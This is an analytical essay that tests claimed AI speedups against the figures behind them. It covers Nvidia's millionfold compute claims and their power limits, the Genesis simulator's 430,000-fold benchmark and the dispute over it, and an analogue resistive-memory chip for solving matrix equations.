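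At Nvidia's conference in March 2022, Huang said that accelerated computing, which means running programs on GPUs, "has sped up computing by a million X" over a decade. According to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022), he was describing GPUs used at the scale of a data centre and combined with machine learning. Machine learning was therefore one of the causes of this speedup rather than what was sped up, but later in the speech he called it a million-times speedup "in AI". TechPowerUp's live coverage (2022) instead reported that accelerated computing had grown in scale by a million times.

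On a call with investors in February 2023, Huang said that Nvidia had made the processing of large language models "a million times faster" in ten years. His example, in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, was work that would have taken "a couple of months in the beginning" and now takes about ten days, a speedup of only about sixfold. Presumably most of the gain went into bigger models, though he didn't say so. In the same answer he explained Amdahl's law, without naming it, and said that Nvidia routinely speeds up whole applications 10-, 20- or 50-fold.

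He also forecast on this call that over the next ten years "we're going to accelerate AI by another million x". According to Insider Monkey's transcript, he listed new chips, new connections between them, new systems, new AI algorithms and new models as the sources of the gain.

In 2024 the forecast became one about size. SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), a report on his talk at a Stanford economics institute, has him predicting that the computational capabilities of AI systems will be a million times bigger in about ten years. In November he gave a rate. The industry, he told a supercomputing conference, was increasing its computing power fourfold a year, and

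**4¹⁰ = 1,048,576**

so fourfold a year and a millionfold a decade are the same claim. The machine transcript of that address by UniScribe contains two other millions. One is the growth of large language models over the past decade. The other is a fall in the cost of computing since 2006, which Nvidia (2024) also reports. A millionfold fall over those 18 years is only about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,150-fold a decade.

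Differences in the annual rate compound into much larger differences over a decade. Earlier that month, Huang told the podcast *No Priors* that computing performance would double or triple each year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024). Over ten years, that is a gain of between 1,024-fold and 59,049-fold. The two forecasts may be compatible if the fourfold rate includes buying more chips and the lower rate doesn't.

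In June 2025, Huang said in London that AI itself had "advanced 1 million times" in ten years, but did not explain what he meant. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'* tried to derive the figure from chip performance. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 peaked at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200 peaks at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The article calls this a 20,000-fold gain, but the ratio is about 1,050. The other factor of a thousand would have to come from using more chips. That December, Huang said on Joe Rogan's podcast that computing performance had increased 100,000-fold in a decade, according to a translated transcript from Futu.

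By 2026 Huang was applying the millionfold figure to demand for computing, which could grow that much without any computer becoming faster. In a March keynote, he said that the computing needed for AI's work had risen about 10,000-fold in two years and the use of AI about 100-fold, which multiply to a million. He offered no measurements and called the increase "the feeling that we all have", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Nvidia (2026) gives the period as "the last few years" rather than two years. In May, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026), he gave the two increases as 1,000-fold and 100-fold, which multiply to 100,000.

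Huang has also predicted a much smaller speedup. In a conversation with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, he said that within five to ten years "things that take ten years are going to take one", and that a year's work would take a month. That is a ten- to twelvefold speedup, though Zee News' *Why Nvidia chief Jensen Huang is not ready to retire?* reports it as a sweeping vision of the future.

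### Nvidia's own breakdown

*Mega Factor*, a post on Nvidia's blog, attributes the millionfold gain to better GPUs and software (1,000-fold), using more GPUs (nearly 100,000-fold), and AI itself. The first two factors alone multiply to nearly 100 million, about a hundred times the claimed gain.

The post's example suggests why. In 2015, training ResNet-50 took nearly a month on one Kepler GPU (the K20X's generation). Nvidia's supercomputer Selene, with thousands of Ampere GPUs (the A100's generation), later did it in under half a minute. That is about 86,000 times as fast, close to the 100,000 that Nvidia credits to scale. But the 86,000 already includes the gain from faster chips. If Selene used 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs for the run, each one was roughly 20 to 40 times as fast as the Kepler chip. Multiplying by another 1,000 for better GPUs would count the gain per chip twice.

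The third part comes from replacing conventional simulations with neural networks. One of Huang's examples in 2022 was FourCastNet, a weather model that he said makes predictions four to five orders of magnitude faster than numerical simulation. This is a speedup of weather prediction, not of machine learning itself, and it excludes the time spent training the network. McGreivy and Hakim's review of fluid simulations gives good reason to check the baseline before accepting such numbers. Nvidia also cites a virus simulation over ten million times larger than one from 15 years earlier, but that figure compares the simulations' size, not how long they took.

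### How much of the growth developers bought

The computing that goes into the largest training runs really has grown at close to Huang's rate. Epoch AI's figures for the period since 2018 split that growth into chip speed, chip numbers and running time. Continued for a full decade, they come to this:

| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 31× |
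| Number of chips | 1.69× | 190× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 70× |
| Total training compute | 3.6× | 415,000× |

Only the first row reflects a faster machine with the same number of chips. The second row comes from developers buying more chips, and the third from running them for longer. Under the strict definition, a job of fixed size would run 31 times faster after ten years on the same number of chips, or about 5,900 times faster if it could use all the extra chips efficiently.

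Two models discussed earlier show a similar split. The first stage of Beam's training took about 400 times the compute of OpenAI's ImageGPT, from 2020. A factor of 54 came from more chip time (135,000 chip-days instead of 2,500) and only about 7.5 from getting more work out of each chip. Neither model set a record for size, so the comparison is weak evidence of the growth rate at the frontier.

The growth in running time can't continue for long. If a three-week run became 70 times longer, it would take four years, and a run started later with better chips and algorithms would finish first. Without longer runs, the same trends would give a 5,900-fold gain in the next decade, so a millionfold gain would need another factor of 170 from something else.

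### The largest clusters and what they cost

Recent figures show the scale that developers have reached. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, reports that more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs are behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2025 that xAI's supercomputer had 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, and Nvidia said in November 2024 that the first Colossus had 100,000 H100s for training Grok 3.

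Spending has grown with them. In March 2026 Huang expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027. A year earlier, he saw $500 billion of demand through 2026 for the Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin. This money increases N far more than P. At the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI estimates, a dollar buys about 54 times as much computing after ten years, so a millionfold increase would take around 18,500 times the spending.

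In the same keynote, Nvidia claimed an even larger gain, "40 million times more compute in just ten years". It was comparing the DGX-1 of April 2016, which had eight P100 chips and a peak of 170 trillion operations per second, with its new platform, Vera Rubin. One Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, reaches 3.6 million trillion operations per second, about 21,000 times the DGX-1's peak. TechSpot notes that the DGX-1 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the Vera Rubin figure is for 4-bit inference. For 8-bit training, it gives the rack's speed as 1.2 million trillion operations per second, about 7,000 times the DGX-1's peak.

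Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack system with a peak of 60 million trillion operations per second, still only about 350,000 times the DGX-1's. Reaching 40 million times the DGX-1's peak would take roughly 1,900 Vera Rubin racks, or 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia seems to be comparing one computer with an entire data centre.

The size of the gain depends on which computer is the baseline, and researchers could already use more than a single DGX-1 at the time. In 2017, Akiba and Suzuki trained ResNet-50 on 1,024 P100s. The 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra are 12,500 times as many as the DGX-1's eight, but about 98 times as many as Akiba and Suzuki used. By Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for the number of bits, a late Blackwell chip is about 200 times as fast as a P100. The combined gain is therefore a factor of about 2.5 million over the DGX-1 and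 about 20,000 over the 2017 cluster.

### How much electricity another million would need

Whatever the source of the past million, the next one has to fit within the world's supply of electricity. Take Colossus 2 as the starting point and suppose that in ten years a single data centre does a million times as many operations per second. Suppose too that chips become 200 times as energy-efficient, the full amount that Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves for conventional chips. Then

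**power = 946 megawatts × 1,000,000 / 200 ≈ 4.7 terawatts**

One data centre would need a third more electricity than the world generates, which is about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of roughly 3.5 terawatts.

The calculation assumes that precision, utilisation and the share of power used for cooling stay the same, and that algorithms don't improve. It overstates the efficiency gain still to come, because the 200-fold gain is counted from 2023. With the roughly 75-fold gain that may remain in 2026, the power needed rises to 12.6 terawatts. Even at the optimistic end of Ho and colleagues' range, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, the data centre would need 0.95 terawatts, more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

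Huang dismisses forecasts of this type. Tom's Hardware reports that, in a discussion at the World Government Summit of how much the world should invest in chip factories, he said one might conclude that AI needs 14 planets, three galaxies and four more suns "if you just assume that computers never get any faster". He is right about calculations that hold efficiency fixed, but this one allows for about as much improvement as physics is thought to permit.

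The money would be as hard to find as the power. Huang said in his 2026 keynote that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion "even when you put nothing on it". At that price, empty data centres with 4.7 terawatts of capacity would cost nearly $190 trillion, well over what the world economy produces in a year.

So a millionfold increase in the raw computing speed of the largest data centre is practically impossible within ten years on conventional chips. Achieving it would require a different kind of hardware or efficiency gains far larger than anyone has shown to be feasible.

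### What better algorithms would change

Huang's 2023 forecast included new algorithms and models, so a millionfold gain could mean training a model with a millionth of the computing that today's methods would need. In that case, better algorithms would directly reduce the power needed.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Over ten years | Power needed with 200-fold better chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 4.7 terawatts |
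| 1.35× | 20× | 240 gigawatts |
| 1.6× | 110× | 43 gigawatts |
| 3× | 59,000× | 80 megawatts |
| 10× | 10 billion× | 473 watts |

The second row is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small models, and the third is roughly the speedrun's rate counted from GPT-2. Threefold is the well-known estimate for pre-training, and tenfold is Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole. At threefold a year, the millionfold gain would need less than a tenth of Colossus 2's power. At tenfold a year, algorithms would deliver the millionfold gain in six years without any new hardware. After ten years, the job would need less power than a single H100 draws, which is a good reason not to compound a tenfold rate for a decade.

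The table therefore moves the whole dispute from chips to algorithms, where the evidence is much weaker. It also wrongly treats the gains from hardware and algorithms as independent. Researchers measured the threefold rate while compute was growing enormously, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain depended on that growth. Someone who assumes threefold progress in a data centre shrunk to 80 megawatts is assuming the gain without the growth that helped to produce it.

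Number formats can also lead to double counting. Training in 4 bits doubles a chip's peak speed, but it works only because researchers found methods that keep the network accurate. A forecaster could therefore count that factor of two under chips and again under algorithms. Multiplying the growth in training compute by Dally's thousandfold gain is also a mistake, because that growth already includes faster chips.

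### The best case for Huang

The strongest evidence for Huang's claim comes from whole systems. Ho and colleagues' limit applies mainly to arithmetic, so a computer that wastes most of its energy elsewhere can improve more than 200-fold. In his 2026 keynote, Huang claimed that the token output of a one-gigawatt data centre would rise 350-fold in two years, between Nvidia's 2024-era systems and Vera Rubin. If that pace lasted, a millionfold gain would take less than five years.

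Nvidia gets gains like these by designing chips, links and software together. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explains that when a job runs on many computers, the processors, the network and the switches can each slow it down. Under Amdahl's law, improving only one of them would leave the others as the bottleneck. Huang also says that a software update raised the output of companies that run models for others from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 on the same hardware.

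He has also underestimated a gain at least once. He promised that the Blackwell racks would deliver 35 times more output per watt than the H100's generation, and SemiAnalysis later measured up to 50 times more.

All of these are gains in inference, where the old systems spent much of their time waiting for memory. Large training runs waste less. Raising utilisation from Beam's 21% to 100% would make a run about five times faster, and Huang thinks data centres could gain another factor of two by wasting less power. Together, these gains would cut the 4.7 terawatts to about 0.5, so one data centre would still use about a seventh of the world's electricity.

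Past warnings about power are a reason for some caution about the calculation above. According to Nvidia's address at the 2024 supercomputing conference, centres such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory recognised around 2010 that the next generation of CPU-based supercomputers would use more energy than a major US city. They moved to GPUs, and the share of the 100 fastest supercomputers with such accelerators rose from 33% to over 70% in the five years before the address. The warning may well have been correct about CPUs, but it failed as a forecast for computing because engineers changed the hardware. The calculation above would fail only if the hardware changed again.

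Forecasts for the next few years are much closer to Huang's rate than the ten-year calculation is. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or growth of about 3.7-fold a year. Huang sees no physical law that would stop data centres from growing to a million chips, and Colossus and its successors suggest that he is right.

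A training run a million times larger than GPT-4's would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is also Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency limit for a three-month run. Batches of 17 million tokens instead of 4 million would raise that limit about 18-fold, so communication delays might not rule out a run of that size, but it would also need enough electricity.

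## The robot simulator said to run 430,000 times faster than reality

Nvidia's figures count arithmetic operations, but the largest speedups claimed in robotics count simulated time. In December 2024, researchers from universities and companies released Genesis, a free program for simulating robots, and claimed that it ran 430,000 times faster than reality. Some headlines, such as Slashdot's *New Physics Sim Trains Robots 430,000 Times Faster Than Reality*, turned this into a claim about training. But the ratio compares simulated time with real time. It doesn't compare Genesis with an earlier way of training a robot, so it isn't a speedup of learning under the strict definition.

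### How a robot practises in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose actions. The policy receives the robot's state, such as its joint angles, and outputs a movement. A reward then scores the outcome, for instance by how far the robot walked before it fell. After many attempts, the computer adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

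A physical robot can practise only in real time, and it wears out. A simulator instead calculates how the robot would move. It uses the position and speed of every part to calculate the forces of motors, gravity and contact, then moves everything forward by a short time step, often a hundredth of a second or less. Developers call each step a frame, although the computer doesn't need to draw a picture.

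A single simulated arm leaves almost all of a GPU's thousands of cores idle, according to *Parallel simulation*, a Genesis World tutorial. The program therefore keeps thousands of copies of the scene in memory and moves them forward together. This suits a GPU well because every copy goes through the same instructions with its own numbers. Adding copies takes little extra time until the cores are busy, and memory limits how many will fit.

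### 30,000 arms at 14 times real time

The 430,000 comes from a short script in an earlier version of the tutorial, Genesis World's *Parallel Simulation*. It puts a Franka arm, a common research robot, on a flat floor and makes 30,000 copies. It sends all of them the same command to move to one fixed pose, then runs 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, this ran at over 43 million frames per second, so

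**43,000,000 × 0.01 = 430,000 seconds of simulated time per second**

This figure adds up the time of all the arms. For any single arm, it comes to

**430,000 / 30,000 = 14.3 seconds of simulated time per second**

The sample output in Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance* shows the same difference between combined speed and the speed of each copy. Each of 30,000 copies runs at 1,433 frames per second. Together they run at 430,000 times real time, but simulating an hour of practice for one arm still takes a little over four minutes.

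The other 29,999 arms are useful only if they do different things. In this script they all start in the same state and get the same command, so the 30 million frames are presumably the same 1,000 frames repeated 30,000 times. That is fine for timing a program, but a robot could learn very little from it.

Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who played a minor part in the project, wrote that an hour of computing gives a robot ten years of training experience. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* treats this as equivalent to the 430,000-fold speedup, but ten years per hour is about 88,000 times real time. At 430,000 times real time, an hour of computing would give 49 years of experience.

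### Stone Tao's test and his correction

Stone Tao, first author of the paper on ManiSkill3, a rival simulator, reran the benchmark and wrote in a critical blog post that the arm was idle for over 90% of the run. Self-collision was off, so the simulator didn't check whether parts of the arm hit each other. The solver, which works out the forces, used its coarsest setting. After correcting these problems, Tao measured 290,000 frames per second, about 1/150 of the speed the Genesis team had claimed.

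The Genesis team replied with a benchmark report on robot arms that stand still, move at random, touch objects or grasp them, and confirmed that the published number came from the static scene. In January 2025 Tao issued a correction admitting errors in his own test. His new figures were 43 million frames per second with self-collision on and 27 million with random actions.

The 430,000-fold figure was real, and making the arm move reduced the simulator's speed by a little over a third. Anyone who cited the 150-fold gap to debunk the figure overstated the slowdown by a factor of about 90.

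The two sides also published opposite results for grasping. Tao had found Genesis to be 3 to 10 times slower than existing simulators. According to Simulately's *Genesis*, the team reported that it was up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill. Correcting the speed measured for an arm in empty space doesn't resolve the disagreement about grasping.

It also doesn't answer Tao's main objection. In a Hacker News discussion before his correction, he wrote that the team's comparisons with other simulators were probably fair, but that such tests are "not indicative of anything useful", because the speed drops significantly once a robot has to learn a task. He contrasted them with the tests of Isaac Gym, the Nvidia simulator that made this approach popular in 2021. Its developers had timed walking and manipulation tasks with many contacts.

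### What later tests found

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one RTX 5070, a less powerful card than the RTX 4090. It timed only the physics, with steps of 0.01 seconds. In one scene, a Franka arm moved at random, with self-collision turned on in the simulators that supported it. In the other, a stack of 27 cubes fell to the floor.

| Simulator | Arm (frames per second) | Cubes (frames per second) |
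|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,750 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 |
| Madrona | not supported | 481,080 |

Genesis was three times as fast as its nearest rival at simulating the arm, but Isaac Lab was 21 times as fast as Genesis at simulating the cubes. Cubes in a pile press on each other and on the floor, and a simulator has to work out the forces at all those contacts together. Switching from the arm to the cubes alone cut Genesis's frame rate about 500-fold.

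The arm result came from running 131,072 copies at 85 frames per second each. Each frame covers 0.01 seconds, so every simulated arm moved at 85% of real speed, and all the copies together ran at 111,000 times real time. These figures are for the largest number of copies each simulator could run, which isn't necessarily its fastest setting, and for an older version of Genesis.

Genesis AI, a company that now supports the project, released the current version, Genesis World 1.0, in May 2026. The documentation still calls Genesis World the "world's fastest physics engine", up to 10 to 80 times faster than other GPU simulators. Some of the arm results above fall within that range, but none of the comparisons with Isaac Lab do.

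Genesis AI's release post, *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), makes a more modest claim about speed, reporting that a rebuilt compiler made the company's benchmarks run up to 4.6 times faster. It also describes a different use for the simulator, which is to test models that Genesis AI trains on data collected from the real world.

A full test covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of attempts at each. It would take one operator with one robot more than 200 hours. The simulator takes less than half an hour, which is over 400 times faster, though using ten robots would reduce the gain to about 40-fold. To check the simulated scores, the company ran three models on 14 tasks both in simulation and on real robots. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.93. These are the company's own figures, but the correlation,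 unlike the 430,000 figure, is evidence of how well the simulation predicts what a real robot will do.

### From simulated experience to a trained robot

A simulator supplies experience. How long training takes also depends on how much experience the policy needs:

**training time ≈ frames needed / frames per second + time spent updating the policy**

Parallel simulation has made some training much faster by this measure. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. They used thousands of simulated robots on one GPU, and the resulting policy worked on the physical robot. They reported a speedup of several orders of magnitude over earlier work.

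*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives a second case. OpenAI's original method for teaching a simulated hand to turn a cube took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight V100 GPUs. Isaac Gym's developers reproduced the result in under an hour on one A100, which is more than 30 times faster on far less hardware.

The closest thing to a timed training result for Genesis is in a tutorial reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Training Locomotion Policies with RL* (2024). The tutorial trains a basic walking policy in under 26 seconds on an RTX 4090, using ideas from Legged Gym, the code behind *Learning to Walk in Minutes*. That is about nine times faster than Rudin's four minutes in that paper, though the robot and graphics card also differ. A ninefold gain is useful, but it is far smaller than the 430,000-fold speedup claimed for the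 simulator.

Some tasks need so much experience that even a very fast simulation takes months. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in 2019, played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months of training, roughly 54,000 times faster than real time. Training still took that long because the system learned far less from each hour of play than people do, who master the game in years.

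McCandlish and colleagues put Dota 2's critical batch size at 10 million observations or more, so that game, at least, was well suited to parallel play. For a task with a smaller critical batch size, much of the data from 30,000 robots simulated at once would add little to each update.

### What shrinks the speedup

Simulator developers disagree on what a frame rate should include. Genesis's 43 million frames per second covers physics alone. Isaac Gym's figures also include calculating observations and rewards. *Isaac Lab* (2025) divides the number of steps by simulation time plus learning time, so its figures are more informative about training.

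Abuelsamen cites measurements from MuJoCo Playground in which updating the policy takes most of the training time and simulating physics takes only a few percent. If physics takes 5%, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only 1.05 times faster.

Rendering camera images slows the simulation much more. A policy needs images to find a cup on a table, though not if it works from joint angles alone. ManiSkill3 reaches just over 30,000 frames per second on an RTX 4090 when it renders images. Genesis's physics-only figure on the same card is about 1,400 times higher.

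Contact slows a simulation because the solver has more forces to work out and often needs shorter time steps. Abuelsamen describes a test in which researchers closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept hold of it. That step ranged from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds, depending on the simulator. With steps of one millisecond, 43 million frames per second would be 43,000 times real time instead of 430,000, even if each frame took no longer to calculate.

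Developers can recover some of the speed by simplifying the robot. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports about 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid with very simple collision shapes and settings chosen for the simulator. Another configuration of the same robot in the same simulator reached at most about 10,600 steps per second.

At 0.01 seconds per frame, a billion frames is about 116 days of simulated time.

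| What the computer does | Time for a billion frames | Multiple of real time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of an arm holding a pose | 23 seconds | 430,000 |
| The same, plus policy updates (physics 5% of the total) | 8 minutes | 21,500 |
| Physics of 27 falling cubes in Genesis | 12.4 hours | 223 |
| Camera images at 30,000 frames per second | 9.3 hours | 300 |
| Cubes, images and policy updates together | 22 hours | about 130 |

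The combined case is more than 3,000 times slower than the headline speed. It uses results from different programs and graphics cards, and 27 cubes are an especially hard test for Genesis. At Isaac Lab's speed for the cubes, the total would fall to about ten hours, nearly all of it spent on images. A walking robot that needs no camera would stay much closer to the 8-minute case.

### The gap between simulation and reality

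A policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator and then fail on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues measured such errors by rolling a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide. They ran the experiment 16 times on a real table, copied the sizes, weights and friction into each simulator, and compared where the cubes ended up after five seconds.

ManiSkill came closest, with the cubes an average of 2.5 centimetres from their real positions. Genesis was off by 4.8 centimetres and Isaac Lab by 5.4. Madrona was the fastest simulator in the falling-cubes test, but it was off by more than two metres because its simulated friction was too weak to stop the cubes sliding.

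Such errors can decide whether a robot works at all. Abuelsamen cites an experiment in which researchers fitted several simulations to a real robot and trained a policy in each. The policy trained in the most accurate simulation grasped the object in 8 of 10 real attempts, while the one trained in the least accurate simulation failed every time. Developers often vary friction and weight at random during training so that a policy doesn't depend on exact values. This helps with small errors, but Zhang and colleagues advise against using it to make up for a simulator that is systematically wrong. Fan, who was enthusiastic about Genesis, conceded that tasks with a lot of contact remain hard to simulate.

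### Tasks without a fast simulator

Robots are a favourable case for simulation because the physics of rigid bodies is well understood and takes little computation. A biologist who wants to know how cells respond to a new drug usually has to wait for real cells to respond. If an experiment takes a day, a learner that uses the results of each round to plan the next can complete at most 365 rounds a year, however many experiments each round contains.

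Software tasks have a similar limit. A language model learning to program has to edit files, run the code and wait for the tests to finish, and there is generally no faster way to find out what a program does than to run it. A developer can start thousands of attempts at once, but the model can't learn from an attempt until it has a result. If each attempt takes an hour and each update waits for a new round of attempts, 1,000 updates take at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Developers can shorten this by updating the model while older attempts are still running, but the model then learns from what an outdated version did.

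*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much waiting slows training. In the usual set-up for training language models to reason, every chip waits for the longest answer in a batch before the model updates. Generating answers while the model updates made training more than 2.5 times faster in the best case, on the same number of GPUs. This removes idle time but doesn't shorten the attempts themselves.

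Models also learn less per hour from long attempts. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas a long programming task may end in a single pass or fail. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. His estimate concerns the maximum amount of information and doesn't measure skill. A few bits about the right task can be more useful than many bits about the next word.

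Reflection AI's Beam spent longer in reinforcement learning than in the first stage of training, but a faster environment would have shortened only the part of that time spent waiting for the environment.

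## An analogue chip and a thermodynamic chip: claims of 1,000 and 10,000 times

Simulators such as Genesis run on ordinary digital chips, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of a further 200-fold gain in energy efficiency applies only to such chips. In October 2025 two groups claimed much larger gains with machines that compute in other ways, though neither claim was about training. Researchers at Peking University reported an analogue circuit that could solve certain equations with 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors. The American company Extropic said its chips, which compute with random noise, could generate images with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses.

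### How a grid of resistors multiplies

A digital chip stores a number as a row of bits, while an analogue computer represents it by a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and uses the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), these machines are fast mainly because they don't read instructions from memory and all their parts work at the same time.

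The Peking University team describes its circuit in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The main component is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is its conductance times the voltage across it, so every resistor performs a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so every wire performs an addition. With voltages V₁, V₂ and so on applied to the columns, the current out of row i is

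**I_i = G_i1 × V₁ + G_i2 × V₂ + …**

where G_i1 is the conductance where row i meets column 1. For example, take a row with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and apply 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The currents are 1 and 4 microamperes, and the wire carries 5.

This is the rule for multiplying a matrix (the grid of conductances) by a vector (the list of voltages). All the rows work at once, so a grid of 100 × 100 resistors does 10,000 multiplications in about the time of one. The resistors also store the matrix, so the circuit saves the energy a GPU uses to fetch it from memory.

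### How feedback solves an equation

Multiplying a matrix A by a vector x gives b = Ax. Finding x from A and b is harder. The number of operations a digital computer needs to do this grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so doubling the size takes eight times as many operations.

The analogue circuit finds x with feedback. It feeds currents that represent b into the rows and connects each row to an amplifier. The amplifiers' output voltages go back into the columns and drive currents through the resistors. As long as the currents in a row don't cancel out, its amplifier keeps changing its output. When the currents cancel out in every row, the output voltages stop changing and are the x that solves Ax = b.

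Zuo and colleagues measured how long this takes for 4 × 4 matrices. The feedback circuit settled in about 120 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a plain multiplication took about 60. For the feedback measurement they used an amplifier roughly 30 times faster than the one on their standard circuit board.

In theory, the settling time depends on the amplifiers, the required accuracy and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue (which is close to zero when the equation is nearly unsolvable), but not on the matrix's size. This isn't enough to show that the chip avoids the cubic growth. Ulmann and colleagues warn that physical time alone is a poor measure of analogue effort, because faster components can always speed up the same calculation. A fairer measure is how far the voltages travel on their way to the answer. By that measure, in the paper's mathematical model, analogue and digital machines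 can solve the same problems in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

### Getting 24 bits out of 3-bit cells

Analogue computers are imprecise. Each of the team's cells has eight conductance levels, so it stores only 3 bits. In one test, the feedback circuit's answers were off by an average of 18.6%. Answers that rough are useless for most purposes, but the team used iterative refinement, a standard numerical method, to make them precise.

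As a one-number example, suppose the equation is 3.4 × x = 10.2, whose solution is 3, but the rough solver can store 3.4 only as 3.

| Cycle | Remaining error in b | Rough correction (error ÷ 3) | New estimate of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | −1.36 | −0.453 | 2.947 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 3.007 |

After each cycle, the method multiplies the latest correction by the true 3.4 to find the remaining error, and then solves for that error. The error in x shrinks 7.5-fold per cycle, a gain of almost 3 bits. The method fails if the rough matrix is too far from the true one.

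The solving step can be crude, but the multiplication that checks the answer has to be precise. The team got that precision by bit-slicing, which splits each number into 3-bit pieces, stores the pieces in separate arrays and adds up the results digitally. This takes many low-precision multiplications, with 288 needed for three cycles in a 12-bit example with a 4 × 4 matrix.

The feedback circuit was an 8 × 8 array on a circuit board, while a separate chip with about a million cells did the precise multiplications. A personal computer controlled both. The solver reached 24-bit precision, comparable to FP32, in nine cycles for a 4 × 4 matrix. The team handled 16 × 16 matrices by splitting them into 4 × 4 blocks and combining the results. After ten cycles, the relative errors were around one part in ten million.

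The team also used the circuit to separate the signals of several phones at a simulated base station, which requires inverting a matrix. The circuit matched the error rate of an FP32 processor after two cycles with 16 antennas and four users, and after three cycles with 128 antennas and eight users. This is an advance in analogue precision, and base stations seem a good place to use it because their matrices are small.

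### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Zuo and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach "could offer a 1,000 times higher throughput" than state-of-the-art digital processors. One of the processors in the comparison is Nvidia's H100, but they divided the GPU's throughput by its number of cores, which is more than 16,000, and compared their circuit with a single core. The figure therefore doesn't mean that their chip would run 1,000 times faster than a whole H100.

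The numbers confirm this reading. The H100's FP32 peak of 67 trillion operations per second is about 4 billion per core, and the paper's benchmark also puts all the digital processors at a few billion.

The factor of 1,000 is a projection, even against one core. The team used its measured settling times to calculate how fast a system with 32 × 32 arrays would solve equations with 128 × 128 matrices, but it hadn't built 32 × 32 feedback arrays. The other gains come from assumed improvements.

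| Step | Gain over one GPU core |
|---|---|
| Measured circuit speeds, projected to 32 × 32 arrays | about 10× |
| 128 × 128 arrays, so that no splitting is necessary | another 10× or so |
| Faster amplifiers, with settling times of 20 and 10 nanoseconds | another 4× |
| Product | about 400× |

The paper rounds this up to "three orders of magnitude". A system 400 times as fast as one core would be about 40 times slower than a whole H100 at its peak, and the 10-fold system would be about 1,600 times slower. A GPU can't reach its peak on one small matrix, but it can process thousands at once.

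The paper states the normalisation openly and gives a reason for it. A GPU core has a few million transistors, about as many as the specialised wireless chip in the same comparison. A manufacturer could also put many analogue arrays on one chip, as Nvidia puts many cores on a GPU. The team hasn't built such a chip, though. The converters that turn analogue signals into digital ones take up most of the system's area and would limit how many arrays fit.

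The energy comparison is more useful because dividing by the number of cores doesn't affect it. At size 128 and FP32 precision, Zuo and colleagues project that their system would be 3 to 5 times as energy-efficient as the digital processors, or nearly 100 times with the assumed improvements. But neural networks can train in 16 bits, where an H100's peak throughput is about 15 times higher than in FP32. That would more than cancel the 3- to 5-fold advantage, although the analogue system would also need fewer cycles and slices at lower precision.

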